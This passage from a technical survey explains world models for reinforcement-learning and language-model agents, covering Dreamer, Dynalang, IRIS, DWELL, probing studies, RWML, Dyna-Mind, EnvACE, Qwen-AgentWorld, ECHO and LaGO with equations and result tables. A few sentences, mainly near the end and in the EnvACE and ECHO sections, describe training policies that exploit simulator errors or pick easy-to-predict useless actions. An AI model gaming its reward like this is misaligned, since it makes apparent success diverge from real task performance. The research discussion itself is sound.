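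Zhu calls a latent control-sufficient if an agent that sees only the latent can do as well as one that sees the whole history. In the mug game, the latent must hold a handful of facts, such as where the agent has looked, whether the mug is clean and whether the valve is open, but it can omit the exact wording of the game's responses.

### The recurrent state-space model

The best-known latent models belong to the Dreamer series. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3. It outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same training settings for all of them, and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data.

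Its world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). The state has two parts: a memory h, which carries information from step to step, and a set of discrete codes z, which describe the current moment. Six networks work with them:

| Part | What it computes | In the mug game, after "open drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) | A memory that includes the new command |
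| Dynamics predictor | ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ \| hₜ) | A guess at what is in the drawer |
| Encoder | zₜ ~ q(zₜ \| hₜ, xₜ) | Codes for what is really there |
| Reward predictor | r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ \| hₜ, zₜ) | 0, since the mug isn't on the table |
| Continue predictor | ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ \| hₜ, zₜ) | 1, since the game goes on |
| Decoder | x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ \| hₜ, zₜ) | A reconstruction of the game's response |

The encoder receives the real observation xₜ, while the dynamics predictor has only the memory. Training brings the two together by minimising

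L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = − ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max( 1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ] )

L_rep = max( 1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ] )

q is the encoder's distribution over codes and p is the dynamics predictor's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly p predicts q, and sg (stop-gradient) marks the distribution held fixed in that term. L_dyn therefore improves the predictor, while L_rep makes the encoder's codes easier to predict. L_pred discourages the encoder from collapsing to codes that carry no information, because the decoder and the other heads couldn't reproduce the observation, reward and end of the game from them.

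Suppose one code records whether the mug is in the drawer, and the mug turns out to be there. If the predictor gave this a probability of 0.5, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it gave 0.01, the divergence is about 4.6. The game hides the mug at random, so 0.5 is the best possible prediction before the agent has looked anywhere. Without the threshold of 1 in the formula, L_rep would push the encoder to stop recording the mug's position because it is hard to predict. With the threshold, a divergence of 0.69 produces no gradient if the other codes add little to it, so the encoder can keep recording the position of the mug the agent is looking for.

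The policy trains on imagined rollouts of 16 steps. Each starts from a state in the stored real experience. The policy chooses an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor supplies the codes that the encoder would have produced from a real observation. The decoder isn't needed. A critic estimates the rewards beyond the last step, and the target for each step is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

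where v is the critic's estimate and λ sets how far the target relies on the imagined rewards instead of on that estimate. Hafner and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for 74% of its value. In the real environment, the policy then acts without any look-ahead.

### Dynalang: text as something to predict

*Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2023) added text to DreamerV3. The resulting agent, Dynalang, can use sentences that aren't instructions. For example, "I put the bowls away" calls for different actions depending on whether the agent is cleaning up or serving dinner, so a direct link from the sentence to an action is hard to learn. But in both cases it helps to predict that the bowls will be in the cupboard.

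At each time step, Dynalang receives one image frame and one text token. An eight-token sentence therefore takes eight steps to arrive, and the agent usually keeps acting meanwhile. The encoder compresses the frame, the token and the memory into one set of codes. The sequence model then predicts the next codes, and the decoder reconstructs the image, token, reward and end signal. As in DreamerV3, the policy trains only on imagined latent states, in rollouts of 15 steps.

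The agent learns what words mean by predicting what it will see, without being told their meanings. If it reads that the bottle is in the living room and sees the bottle there 30 steps later, remembering the sentence would have made that view easier to predict. Training therefore connects the words with the view, even if no reward depends on the bottle.

Lin and colleagues tested Dynalang in four kinds of environment. The table also shows which parts come from a pretrained language model.

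| Environment | Text the agent receives | Pretrained language-model weights | Real steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGrid, a small simulated house | Tasks and hints | None | 50 million | Beat two model-free agents |
| Messenger, a game with three stages | A manual for each game | T5-small, for word vectors | 1, 25 and 50 million | Beat the same agents and a specialised one |
| VLN-CE, scans of real homes | Directions to follow | T5-small, for word vectors | 30 million | Beat one model-free agent, but not the best specialised methods |
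| LangRoom, a room with four objects | Questions about colours | None | 45 million | Learned to look, then answer |

T5-small, a 60-million-parameter language model from Google, turns each sentence of a manual or instruction into word vectors, which Dynalang receives as input. Dynalang also uses T5's tokenizer, which only splits text into pieces. Dynalang's encoder, sequence model, decoder, policy and critic all start untrained, so no pretrained language model predicts the next state.

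HomeGrid has a rule much like the one about the valve. Each bin opens with only one of three actions (pedal, grasp or lift), the correct action is random in each episode, and a wrong attempt breaks the bin temporarily or permanently. Dynalang scored higher when it received hints that named the correct action. R2D2, one of the model-free agents, did worse as the text became more varied.

These comparisons use only two training runs per method. Dynalang is also much larger, with 281 million parameters in HomeGrid compared with 27 million for R2D2. Lin and colleagues found that the model-free agents didn't benefit from more parameters, but the largest version they tried had only 37 million.

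The Dynalang paper also tests versions of the agent that use more of T5. One version processes the text together with image features in a frozen T5, and another trains T5 further. On the first stage of Messenger, Dynalang beat all these versions even when it learned its word vectors from scratch. A pretrained language model therefore doesn't automatically help a world model, although the model used in these tests, T5-small, is tiny by current standards.

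### What Dynalang gained from text alone

The world model can also train on text alone. Lin and colleagues feed in blank images and actions, and switch off the losses for images, rewards and end signals. Afterwards, the agent trains in the environment as usual.

They tested this on the second stage of Messenger, where an agent that starts with untrained word vectors struggles. Pretraining on a small number of game manuals closed much of the gap to an agent with T5's vectors. Pretraining on TinyStories, a set of two million short stories written by GPT-4, raised final performance above that of the T5 agent.

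The stories don't describe Messenger's rules, and the text the pretrained model generates from them is barely grammatical. One continuation reads "she was placing, she saw a". The benefit of pretraining probably came from learning how words relate to one another, which left less to learn during play. Dynalang is good evidence that a world model can use language as an observation, but much weaker evidence that a language model's knowledge of the world can replace experience, because the agent still needed up to 50 million real steps to learn what simple sentences meant.

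### IRIS: the language-model recipe without language

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduces the Atari agent IRIS. An autoencoder learns to turn each game frame into K codes from a fixed vocabulary and to reconstruct the frame from those codes. A GPT-like transformer then uses the codes and actions so far to predict the next frame one code at a time, as an LLM simulator predicts a response one token at a time. The policy trains entirely inside the model, on frames that the autoencoder reconstructs from the predicted codes.

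Micheli and colleagues tested IRIS on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Scores are normalised so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level. IRIS averaged 1.046, a record at the time for methods that don't search ahead before acting. The average depends heavily on a few easy games. In Boxing, IRIS scored 70.1 points against 12.1 for humans, a normalised score of 5.8, which alone adds 0.22 to the average. Researchers therefore often prefer the interquartile mean, which ignores the top and bottom quarters of the scores.

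| Agent | Method | Mean | Interquartile mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | Latent model with search | 1.943 | – | 14 |
| IRIS (2022) | Transformer over image codes | 1.046 | 0.501 | 10 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | RSSM | 1.150 | 0.521 | 10 |
| EASimulus (January 2026) | Image codes, plus prediction of changes | 1.818 | 1.004 | 12 |
| MeanQ-BBF (November 2026) | Model-free | – | 0.96 | – |

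*From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) reports the EASimulus and DreamerV3 results. Its method trains a world model to predict both the observation and which parts of it will change. MeanQ-BBF, from *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026), is a model-free agent that averages the value estimates of five networks and never trains on imagined rollouts. It performs nearly as well as the best world model without search, but each of its networks also learns to predict future latents, which improves its internal features.

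The typical score is now about twice that of IRIS, but EASimulus still beats humans in fewer than half the games. None of the agents in the table uses a pretrained language model. General-purpose vision-language models do poorly when they play Atari games directly. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained with reinforcement learning on a single game beat every vision-language model tested in 14 of 16 games.

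IRIS's world model can't simulate game levels missing from its training data, so the policy can't practise them. General knowledge might fix this. In Frostbite, the player reaches the next level by building an igloo and entering it, which rarely happens by chance. Micheli and colleagues call this a double exploration problem because the agent has to find the new level twice, first in the real game so that the model can learn it, and then in the model. IRIS scored about 259 points in Frostbite, against 4,335 for humans. A model trained on text about the game could in principle predict what entering the igloo does before any agent had tried it.

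### LanGWM: language during training only

A latent model that learns only from images may fail when its surroundings look different from those it was trained on. In *LanGWM*, Poudel, Pandya and colleagues (2023) use language to make the latent representation depend less on appearance. They reason that words group things by what they are, so an unfamiliar chair is still called a chair, and that similar words have similar vectors.

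LanGWM hides up to three objects in a camera image behind rectangles and describes each object's type, direction and distance with the template "If you look {distance} in the {direction}, you will see {object}". BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, converts the description into vectors with its weights kept fixed. An autoencoder receives the masked image and these vectors and predicts the depth of the whole scene, including the hidden parts. To fill in a hidden chair correctly, it must learn how the word "chair" relates to the shape.

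The model then discards the text vectors and passes only the visual ones to a world model based on DreamerV2. When the agent is deployed, it gets an empty description at every step, so a robot wouldn't have to run BERT.

Poudel and colleagues tested LanGWM in iGibson, a simulator of home interiors, where the agent has to reach a given point. After 100,000 real steps, it achieved the best results so far outside its training distribution. However, the descriptions also give the autoencoder the type and position of objects, and it is trained to produce a depth map, so it gets much more information than camera images alone provide. Testing a version that received the same labels as plain numbers would show how much of the gain comes from language.

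### DWELL: latent dynamics inside a vision-language model

*Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DWELL, which uses pretrained knowledge much more directly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that processes images and text, serves as both world model and policy. Its original weights stay fixed, and two small sets of additional weights, called LoRA adapters, specialise it for the two roles.

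The latent state is an ordered set of vectors. As in an RSSM, DWELL computes it in two ways: z from the previous state, the action and the new image, and ẑ from the previous state and action alone. The loss is

L = ‖ ẑₜ − sg(zₜ) ‖² + α d( Γ(zₜ), eₜ ) + β L_rew + η L_reg

The first term trains the prediction, and the second keeps information about the image in the latent. eₜ is an embedding of the image from V-JEPA2, a separate pretrained vision model. Γ is a learned mapping between the latent and eₜ, and d measures the difference that remains after the mapping. Because the latent is compared with an embedding instead of the image itself, DWELL needs no decoder. L_rew trains the reward predictor on states that the model has rolled forward without new images, since the predictor will be used on such states during imagination. L_reg further helps prevent collapse.

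DWELL alternates between real interaction and imagined practice, and keeps retraining its world model. The table shows success rates for agents with the same backbone and amount of real interaction. LeWorldModel learns its own latent space and passes its predictions to the same kind of policy.

| Method | Sokoban (box puzzles) | FrozenLake (grid with holes) | Navigation | PrimitiveSkill (robot arm) | EB-ALFRED (household tasks) | Average |
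|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29% | 22% | 28% | 7% | 6% | 18% |
| GRPO | 21% | 19% | 73% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| LeWorldModel | 44% | 29% | 29% | 4% | 13% | 24% |
| DWELL | 53% | 51% | 39% | 28% | 18% | 38% |

DWELL had the best result in four of the five environments, but GRPO did far better in Navigation. DWELL's robot-arm score of 28% is doubtful, because the paper's four separate task scores for it average 21%. With the lower figure, DWELL's overall average would be 36%, still the highest.

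The gap between DWELL and LeWorldModel suggests that prediction works better in a representation the policy can already use, though some of the gain may come from V-JEPA2. General knowledge in a larger model helped even more in these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 60% without any training in the environments, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 10% before training.

*SLIP-VLA* (2026) predicts latents of the future scene to guide a robot's choice of action. A vision-language model encodes the camera images and the instruction, and a second network uses the result to predict the latents in a single step. The system never decodes these latents into images.

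### Latent and text states compared

| | Latent state | Text state |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per step | Usually one pass through a small network | One pass through a large model for every token |
| Readability | Only through a decoder, if there is one | Direct |
| Error checking | Distance from the encoder's latent; errors in predicted rewards | Comparison with real text, rules, programs or a judge |
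| Prior knowledge | None by default; possible through word vectors or a pretrained backbone | Built in, including wrong assumptions |

Predicting latent vectors can take far less compute than generating text. An 8-billion-parameter simulator needs about 350 passes to write a WebShop page of about 350 tokens. The largest Dynalang model has 281 million parameters and needs one pass per imagined step. If compute is roughly proportional to parameters times passes, the simulator uses about 10,000 times as much per step. Latent models can lose much of this advantage. IRIS predicts its codes one at a time and decodes every frame for the policy, and Lim and colleagues list its training time as 168 hours per game on an A100 GPU. DreamerV3 takes 12 hours on a V100, an older and slower GPU. DWELL runs a 3-billion-parameter model for each imagined step.

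Latent rollouts are harder to check than text rollouts. Anyone can read a text rollout and notice an error, such as a mug becoming clean while a valve was shut. Latents must first be decoded into something people can inspect, such as images. Lin and colleagues decoded two futures that Dynalang imagined after reading that some papers and a bottle were in the living room. In one, the papers were on the table and the model predicted a reward for picking them up, while in the other, the bottle was there and it predicted no reward. But Dynalang's policy acts on the latent, so the decoded image may be missing a detail that affects the policy's choice. DWELL has no decoder, so its rollouts can't be inspected this way.

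**Error checking.** A program can test whether a file named in a text prediction exists. The natural way to check a latent prediction is to encode the real observation once it arrives and measure the distance between the two. This takes little compute and happens at every training step. However, the encoder is part of the model, so a small distance can mean either that the prediction was accurate or that the latent has lost the important information. Comparing predicted rewards with real ones avoids this problem, but in the mug game there is no reward to compare until the mug reaches the table.

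**Prior knowledge.** An LLM simulator with the valve rule in its prompt may apply it in the first game. Dynalang can take the same sentence as input, but it must first train on many games in which such sentences turn out to be true. However, a latent model trained from scratch has no false assumptions about taps to unlearn. Starting from scratch is often better for images and fast control, where real steps are easy to collect and a text description would lose much of the scene. An LLM simulator has the advantage when the environment already consists of text and real steps are hard to collect.

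## Learning environment dynamics inside the agent's own network

DWELL uses one pretrained model as both world model and policy, but the policy still practises on imagined rollouts. A simpler approach is to train the agent to predict the results of its actions and then let it act as usual, in the hope that learning to predict also improves its choices. This can only work if a network that predicts text comes to represent the situation the text describes. Researchers have looked for such representations inside trained networks.

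### What probes find in hidden vectors

As a transformer reads a text, it computes a hidden vector h at each token. A probe is a small model trained to predict a particular fact from h. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes Wh + b, with a matrix W and a vector b learned from labelled examples. To test whether a language model playing the mug game keeps track of the valve, one would record h after many histories, label each h with the valve's true position, train the probe on some of them without changing the language model, and test it on the rest.

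In the best-known experiment, described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT on sequences of Othello moves without showing it the board or the rules. A probe with one hidden layer could then read the contents of the squares from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes did much worse until Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white.

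In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes on Llama 2 models to recover the approximate locations of places and dates of historical figures from their names. These facts are fixed, but an agent needs to track a changing state. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard came closer to this in a 2023 study of a model trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Using probes, they recovered the state of the grid partway through a program, although the training data did not include these intermediate states.

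An accurate probe shows that h contains enough information to infer the state, but not that the network uses this information. The probe may also do some of the inference itself. In the mug game, h might record only that the words "open valve" appeared earlier, and the probe would learn that this means the valve is open.

The Othello and robot studies each address one of these problems. Li and colleagues edited h so that the probe would read a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation. Jin and Rinard trained new probes to read what the grid would look like if the robot's commands had different meanings. If the probes were working out the grid entirely by themselves, they should learn either set of meanings equally well. The new probes were less accurate, so the model's vectors must be better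 suited to the real meanings.

However, a network can predict well and contain states that a probe can read without having a coherent model of its environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The predicted turns were nearly always legal, and a probe could usually recover the current intersection. But two routes to the same intersection should allow the same continuations, and in the model's predictions they often did not. The street map implied by these predictions contained roads that don't exist, and the model often failed when the researchers forced it to take a detour.

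A transformer trained on random walks through the city did much better on these tests than one trained on efficient routes. This matters for agents that learn from expert demonstrations, because those demonstrations rarely show what happens after a mistake.

### Early Experience: trying what the expert did not do

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, let the agent see what happens when it departs from expert demonstrations. At each state in the demonstrations, the agent proposes several other actions. The researchers carry out each one in the real environment and record the next state, without needing a reward.

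In their first method, implicit world modelling, the agent's own network learns to predict the results of both the expert's actions and its own alternatives. Training uses the same SFT loss as for a simulator, but here it updates the policy's weights. The network then learns to imitate the expert's actions, and it doesn't have to write out predictions when it acts.

Their other method, self-reflection, has the model compare the results of the expert's action with those of its own and explain why the expert's is better. For example, it may explain that a red shirt matches the requested colour but exceeds the budget. The model then learns to write the explanation first, followed by the expert's action.

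The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. All three methods used the same number of training steps.

| Benchmark | Imitation only | World modelling, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

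Self-reflection helped most in TravelPlanner and ScienceWorld, where the agent has to satisfy many constraints or plan a long procedure. Implicit world modelling did well where the environment responds predictably. It raised success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 63.3% to 78.1%.

The method needs fewer demonstrations but more real interaction. With an eighth of the WebShop demonstrations, it beat imitation on the full set, but the additional transitions can outnumber the expert's by about ten to one. It also requires being able to return to each of the expert's states and try a different action. Agents that continued training with GRPO performed better when they started from these checkpoints than from imitation alone. Li and colleagues also tested this kind of warm start in *From Word to World*.

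The benefit may be less robust than it appears in the table. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) repeated the comparison. Implicit world modelling scored 83.1% against 82.5% for imitation with Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, and 43.3% against 43.7% with Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench. This version mixed the prediction and imitation data in one stage, which may explain part of the difference from the table's results. Its imitation baseline on ALFWorld was also stronger, which left less room for improvement.

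### RWML: rewarding predictions with the right meaning

The same paper introduces Reinforcement World Model Learning (RWML), which needs no expert. The agent attempts the training tasks itself, and each step of an attempt, successful or not, becomes an example made of the history, the action and the real next state s.

For each example, training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent's model receives the history and the action, reasons about them, and writes a predicted next state ŝ. It does this 8 times in ALFWorld and 16 times in τ²-Bench.
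2. A separate embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, converts ŝ and s into vectors E(ŝ) and E(s).
3. The distance between them is d = 1 − cos( E(ŝ), E(s) ), where the cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.
4. The reward is 1 if d is below a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO makes the reasoning and predictions that earned a 1 more likely.

In ALFWorld, τ is 0.2. Suppose the real response in the mug game is "Nothing comes out of the tap". The prediction "The tap stays dry" might have a cosine similarity of 0.88 with it, so its distance is 0.12 and its reward is 1. The prediction "The mug is now clean" might have a cosine similarity of 0.70, so its distance is 0.30 and its reward is 0.

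The threshold must suit the environment. According to the paper, a threshold above about 0.5 lets a vague description of almost any next state earn the reward, while one below 0.1 requires close to an exact match.

**Filtering out easy steps.** A second model, fine-tuned on a tenth of the data, first tries to predict each of the remaining steps ten times. RWML counts a step as easy if this model gets it right at least once, and keeps only a tenth of the easy steps. Without this filter, success on ALFWorld fell to 2.9%, below the untrained agent's 13.0%. About 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's actions in ALFWorld were invalid, and the results of these invalid actions dominated the training. The filter mattered much less when the data came from a script that made no invalid moves.

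About 60% of the next states in τ²-Bench are structured records returned by tools. A missing field can make a record useless while barely changing its embedding, so RWML rewards these predictions for their text overlap with the real response. It also replaces the values in the records with their types, such as "string" for a name, so the agent learns what kind of information each tool returns, not the details of particular customers. RWML reached 38.8% on τ²-Bench, compared with 34.7% when it used the embedding reward alone.

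The table shows average success rates. The ALFWorld agent is Qwen2.5-7B and the τ²-Bench agent is Qwen3-8B.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| SFT on next states | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| GRPO on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| SFT on next states, then GRPO on task success | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then GRPO on task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

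On τ²-Bench, RWML did about as well as reinforcement learning with task-success rewards, without using information about which attempts had succeeded. On ALFWorld, it could not replace training on task rewards, but it worked well as a stage before that training.

SFT on the same transitions made both agents worse. It trained them to write the next state without reasoning, which may have made them less likely to reason before acting. It also damaged their general knowledge more than RWML did. On MMLU-Redux, a test of academic subjects, the ALFWorld agent lost 10 points after SFT and 2 after RWML. Early Experience gets better results with a similar loss, probably because it then uses imitation training, which teaches the network to act again.

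RWML improved the model's predictions. People who did not know which model had written a prediction judged whether it contained everything important for the task. The pass rate rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-Bench. By RWML's own reward, the final pass rates were 76% and 74%, so the reward probably accepts some predictions that would mislead the agent.

One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. The agent needs a knife, and the trained model predicts a countertop with a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop has no knife, though it has two butter knives, which ALFWorld treats as a different object. The prediction resembles the real countertop, but an agent that trusted it would make a wasted trip.

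Some of the improvement in acting came from wasting fewer actions. The share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8% on τ²-Bench, and the share of invalid or inefficient actions fell from 59.3% to 39.5% on ALFWorld.

### Dyna-Mind: putting real outcomes into the agent's reasoning

RWML trains the agent to predict and to act in separate exercises, whereas *Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent to predict as part of its reasoning before each action.

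The first stage, ReSim, builds the training examples by search. From a given state, a model tries several sequences of actions in the real environment, and a value model estimates how promising each one is. A language model then summarises the results as one piece of reasoning, such as "if I open the drawer, I will find only cutlery, so I should try the cupboard". Because the search runs in the real environment, the predictions in these examples are real outcomes. The agent learns from the examples to write such reasoning without doing the search.

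The second stage, Dyna-GRPO, uses reinforcement learning. The agent writes its reasoning and a short plan, the environment carries out the plan, and the agent revises its reasoning after seeing what happened. Training then makes successful revised answers more likely even when the agent can't see the future states. These rounds alternate with ordinary GRPO.

Yu and colleagues also had a language model compare each agent's imagined outcomes with the real ones and give a simulation score from 0 to 1. The results below are for familiar kinds of ALFWorld tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent.

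| Training | Success rate | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 59.4% | 0.34 |
| Imitating ReSim's reasoning | 78.9% | 0.37 |
| ReSim, then GRPO | 87.0% | 0.38 |
| ReSim, then Dyna-GRPO | 92.5% | 0.43 |

Learning from ReSim instead of DeepSeek-R1 raised success by almost 20 points but the simulation score by only 0.03, so more accurate prediction is unlikely to explain most of the gain. ReSim's reasoning may be easier for a small model to imitate, because it is about a twelfth as long as DeepSeek-R1's and is almost entirely about comparing plans. Yu and colleagues used only tasks that all their reasoning sources had solved, so ReSim did not benefit from harder examples.

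The evidence for Dyna-GRPO is better, because it improved both success and simulation over ordinary GRPO. On AndroidWorld, where an agent operates a phone from screenshots, Dyna-GRPO succeeded 31.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for GRPO. But it also takes extra steps in the actual environment to see how plans turn out.

Yu and colleagues also found that agents tended to simulate more accurately in successful attempts. This correlation doesn't establish causation, since easy tasks are easier to both predict and complete.

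### EnvACE: an agent that plays its own environment

EnvACE removes the real environment from training. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) call the method world rehearsal. A single model makes a tool call, writes the tool's response, and continues as if the response were real. A program or a language model then judges whether the attempt completed the task. GRPO uses this judgment as the reward to train the model on both its actions and its invented responses, with a separate average for each role.

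This reward doesn't depend on whether the invented responses match real ones. If the model simulates water running from the tap while the valve is shut, and the attempt succeeds, training reinforces the false response along with the actions. The model could therefore learn to simulate a world in which tasks are easier than in the real one.

Even so, the agent improved in real tests. On τ²-Bench, an 8-billion-parameter agent scored 36.7%, compared with 31.2% for standard GRPO. Xu and colleagues attribute this gain to what the model learns about the environment by simulating it. When they used a separate network to simulate the environment, so that the acting network never learned to write the environment's responses, the agent scored 35.5%. Sharing one network accounts for only 1.2 of the 5.5 points, and the rest must come from something else, such as practice on varied responses.

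The trained model can also rehearse a task privately before attempting it. With two parallel rehearsals, the average score on τ²-Bench and a multi-turn tool-use test rose from 36.7% to 40.9%. When the untrained model did the rehearsing, the score was 36.8%, so the extra computing time alone didn't help. These figures come from a single run.

### Qwen-AgentWorld's warm-up experiment

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports the largest gains across different kinds of task. The Qwen Team took a 35-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as a simulator and trained it on single-step prediction with reinforcement learning. The model read a history and an action, reasoned, and wrote the next observation. It made no tool calls and completed no tasks during this training. The team then tested it as an agent without further training.

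| Benchmark | What the agent does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Completes command-line tasks | 33.25 | 39.55 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | 64.47 | 67.86 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solves harder software problems | 42.18 | 47.42 |
| WideSearch (F1 by item) | Collects facts from the web | 33.38 | 46.17 |
| Claw-Eval | Handles everyday digital work | 53.60 | 64.88 |
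| QwenClawBench | Handles everyday digital work | 39.76 | 49.43 |
| BFCL v4 | Calls software functions | 62.29 | 71.25 |

The Qwen Team's explanation is that the agent learned to predict the result of an action before taking it. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the agent expected a routing setting to fix the problem and ran out of time trying variations of it. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before consulting the routing setting, so it changed the list of valid addresses.

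The team also looked for explicit predictions in the agents' reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and compared them with what happened next. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. This fits the explanation, but the measure includes only steps where an agent chose to predict, and the trained agent may have chosen easier steps.

### Better prediction or more practice at reasoning

The warm-up experiment compares the same model before and after training, with no control group. To predict an observation, the model has to read a long history, keep track of details and follow formatting instructions. Reinforcement learning on any task with the same demands might also have produced a better agent.

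The pattern of gains gives this alternative some support. Scores on the last three benchmarks in the table rose by an average of 10 points, compared with about 7 for the other four, even though those three test kinds of environment that were absent from the prediction training. Knowledge of how particular environments respond should help most in those environments. The Qwen Team takes the gains in unfamiliar environments as a sign that prediction is a general habit of thought, but a general improvement in reasoning would produce the same pattern.

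A control experiment for RWML trained the same models on the same data for the same length of time, but rewarded any prediction in the correct format. Success rose only to 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-Bench, compared with 32.6% and 38.8% for RWML. This rules out better formatting and exposure to the data as the main causes of RWML's gains. The control is a weaker test of whether practice at reasoning explains them, because once every prediction in a group has the right format, all the rewards are equal and GRPO provides no learning signal. The control models probably got much less useful practice.

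Zhang and colleagues had a model write reasons for the expert's actions, then trained the agent on these reasons without showing it where other actions led. Success on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Training on poor reasoning can therefore make an agent worse, but the experiment didn't test practice with a reliable reward.

The strongest evidence against the reasoning explanation comes from a method that adds no reasoning. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained terminal agents with the loss

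L = L_GRPO + λ L_env

where L_env is the ordinary next-token loss on the terminal's output and λ is 0.05. With and without the second term, the agents used the same GRPO recipe and had the same opportunity to practise reasoning. The second term also lets them learn from failed attempts, which still show how the terminal responds.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, adding the second term raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 2.70% to 5.17% and Qwen3-14B's from 5.17% to 10.79%. The numbers of successes are small (12 and 23 out of 445 attempts for Qwen3-8B), but results on three other test sets also improved. An agent already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (7.64% to 7.87%) but improved on the other three.

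ECHO's agents also became much better at predicting terminal output in another model's attempts. GRPO alone made the agents more successful but barely changed this ability, so task rewards can improve how an agent acts without much improving its predictions.

Putting too much weight on prediction can make an agent worse. When λ was 0.2, some agents fell into choosing useless actions whose results were easy to predict. In the mug game, such an agent might keep trying to open a cupboard that is already open.

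A more decisive control would train two copies of a model on the same histories and actions, with equally demanding reasoning and the same kind of reward. One copy would predict the environment's real responses, and the other would predict responses from an altered environment with equally regular rules, such as a mug game in which the tap runs only while the valve is shut. If knowledge of the real dynamics causes the gain, the first copy should act better in the real game. If both improve equally, the cause is practice at reasoning or prediction in general. The test resembles Jin and Rinard's altered commands, but it measures the agent's actions rather than what a probe can read.

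### LaGO: guiding a separate learner

A language model's internal knowledge can also help a smaller agent that learns online. *LaGO* (Liu, Huang and Wu, 2026) uses the model's hidden vectors to suggest actions, and cites the probing studies as a reason to expect useful knowledge in those vectors.

As in KALM, new layers convert a robot's numeric states and actions into vectors that Llama-2-7B can read alongside a description of the task. Another new layer converts the model's final hidden vector into a prediction of the next action. These layers learn from expert demonstrations and then stay fixed. A separate policy with only about 57,000 parameters trains by PPO in the real environment, with the loss

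L = L_PPO + β L_prior

When actions are discrete, L_prior is −log π(a* | s), where a* is the language model's suggestion and π is the small policy. If the policy gives the suggested action a probability of 0.05, this term is about 3.0, and at 0.5 it is about 0.7. Minimizing the term makes the policy more likely to try the suggestion, but training on real rewards can still lead it to choose a different action.

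LaGO raised average success from 15.1% to 27.2% after 1.5 million real steps in CLEVR-Robot, and from 2.7% to 15.2% after 20 million in Meta-World. Most of the gain was on tasks covered by the demonstrations. On new tasks in CLEVR-Robot, success rose from 0.7% to 14.0% on the hard ones but only from 13.8% to 14.8% on the easy ones.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the language model's general knowledge, because the PPO baseline had no access to the demonstrations. For a fairer comparison, the guide could have been a small network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. Liu and colleagues tried a smaller language model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). It gave worse guidance, and on some Meta-World tasks the policy did worse than with no guide. This shows that the choice of model matters, but the two models differ in both size and what they learned from text.

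In Meta-World, the Llama-based guide also controlled the robot better than the small policy it had trained, so LaGO's practical advantage there is that the policy is small enough to run quickly. LaGO doesn't predict what an action will do, so its results can't show whether the language model has learned how these environments work or only which actions experts tend to choose.

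## How prediction errors grow and distort learning

A simulator that scores well on single steps may still not be useful over a whole rollout, because it takes its own earlier predictions as input and one mistake can affect everything that follows. The policy also changes in response to simulated rewards during training, so it may learn to seek out situations where the simulator is wrong.

### From one step to a whole rollout

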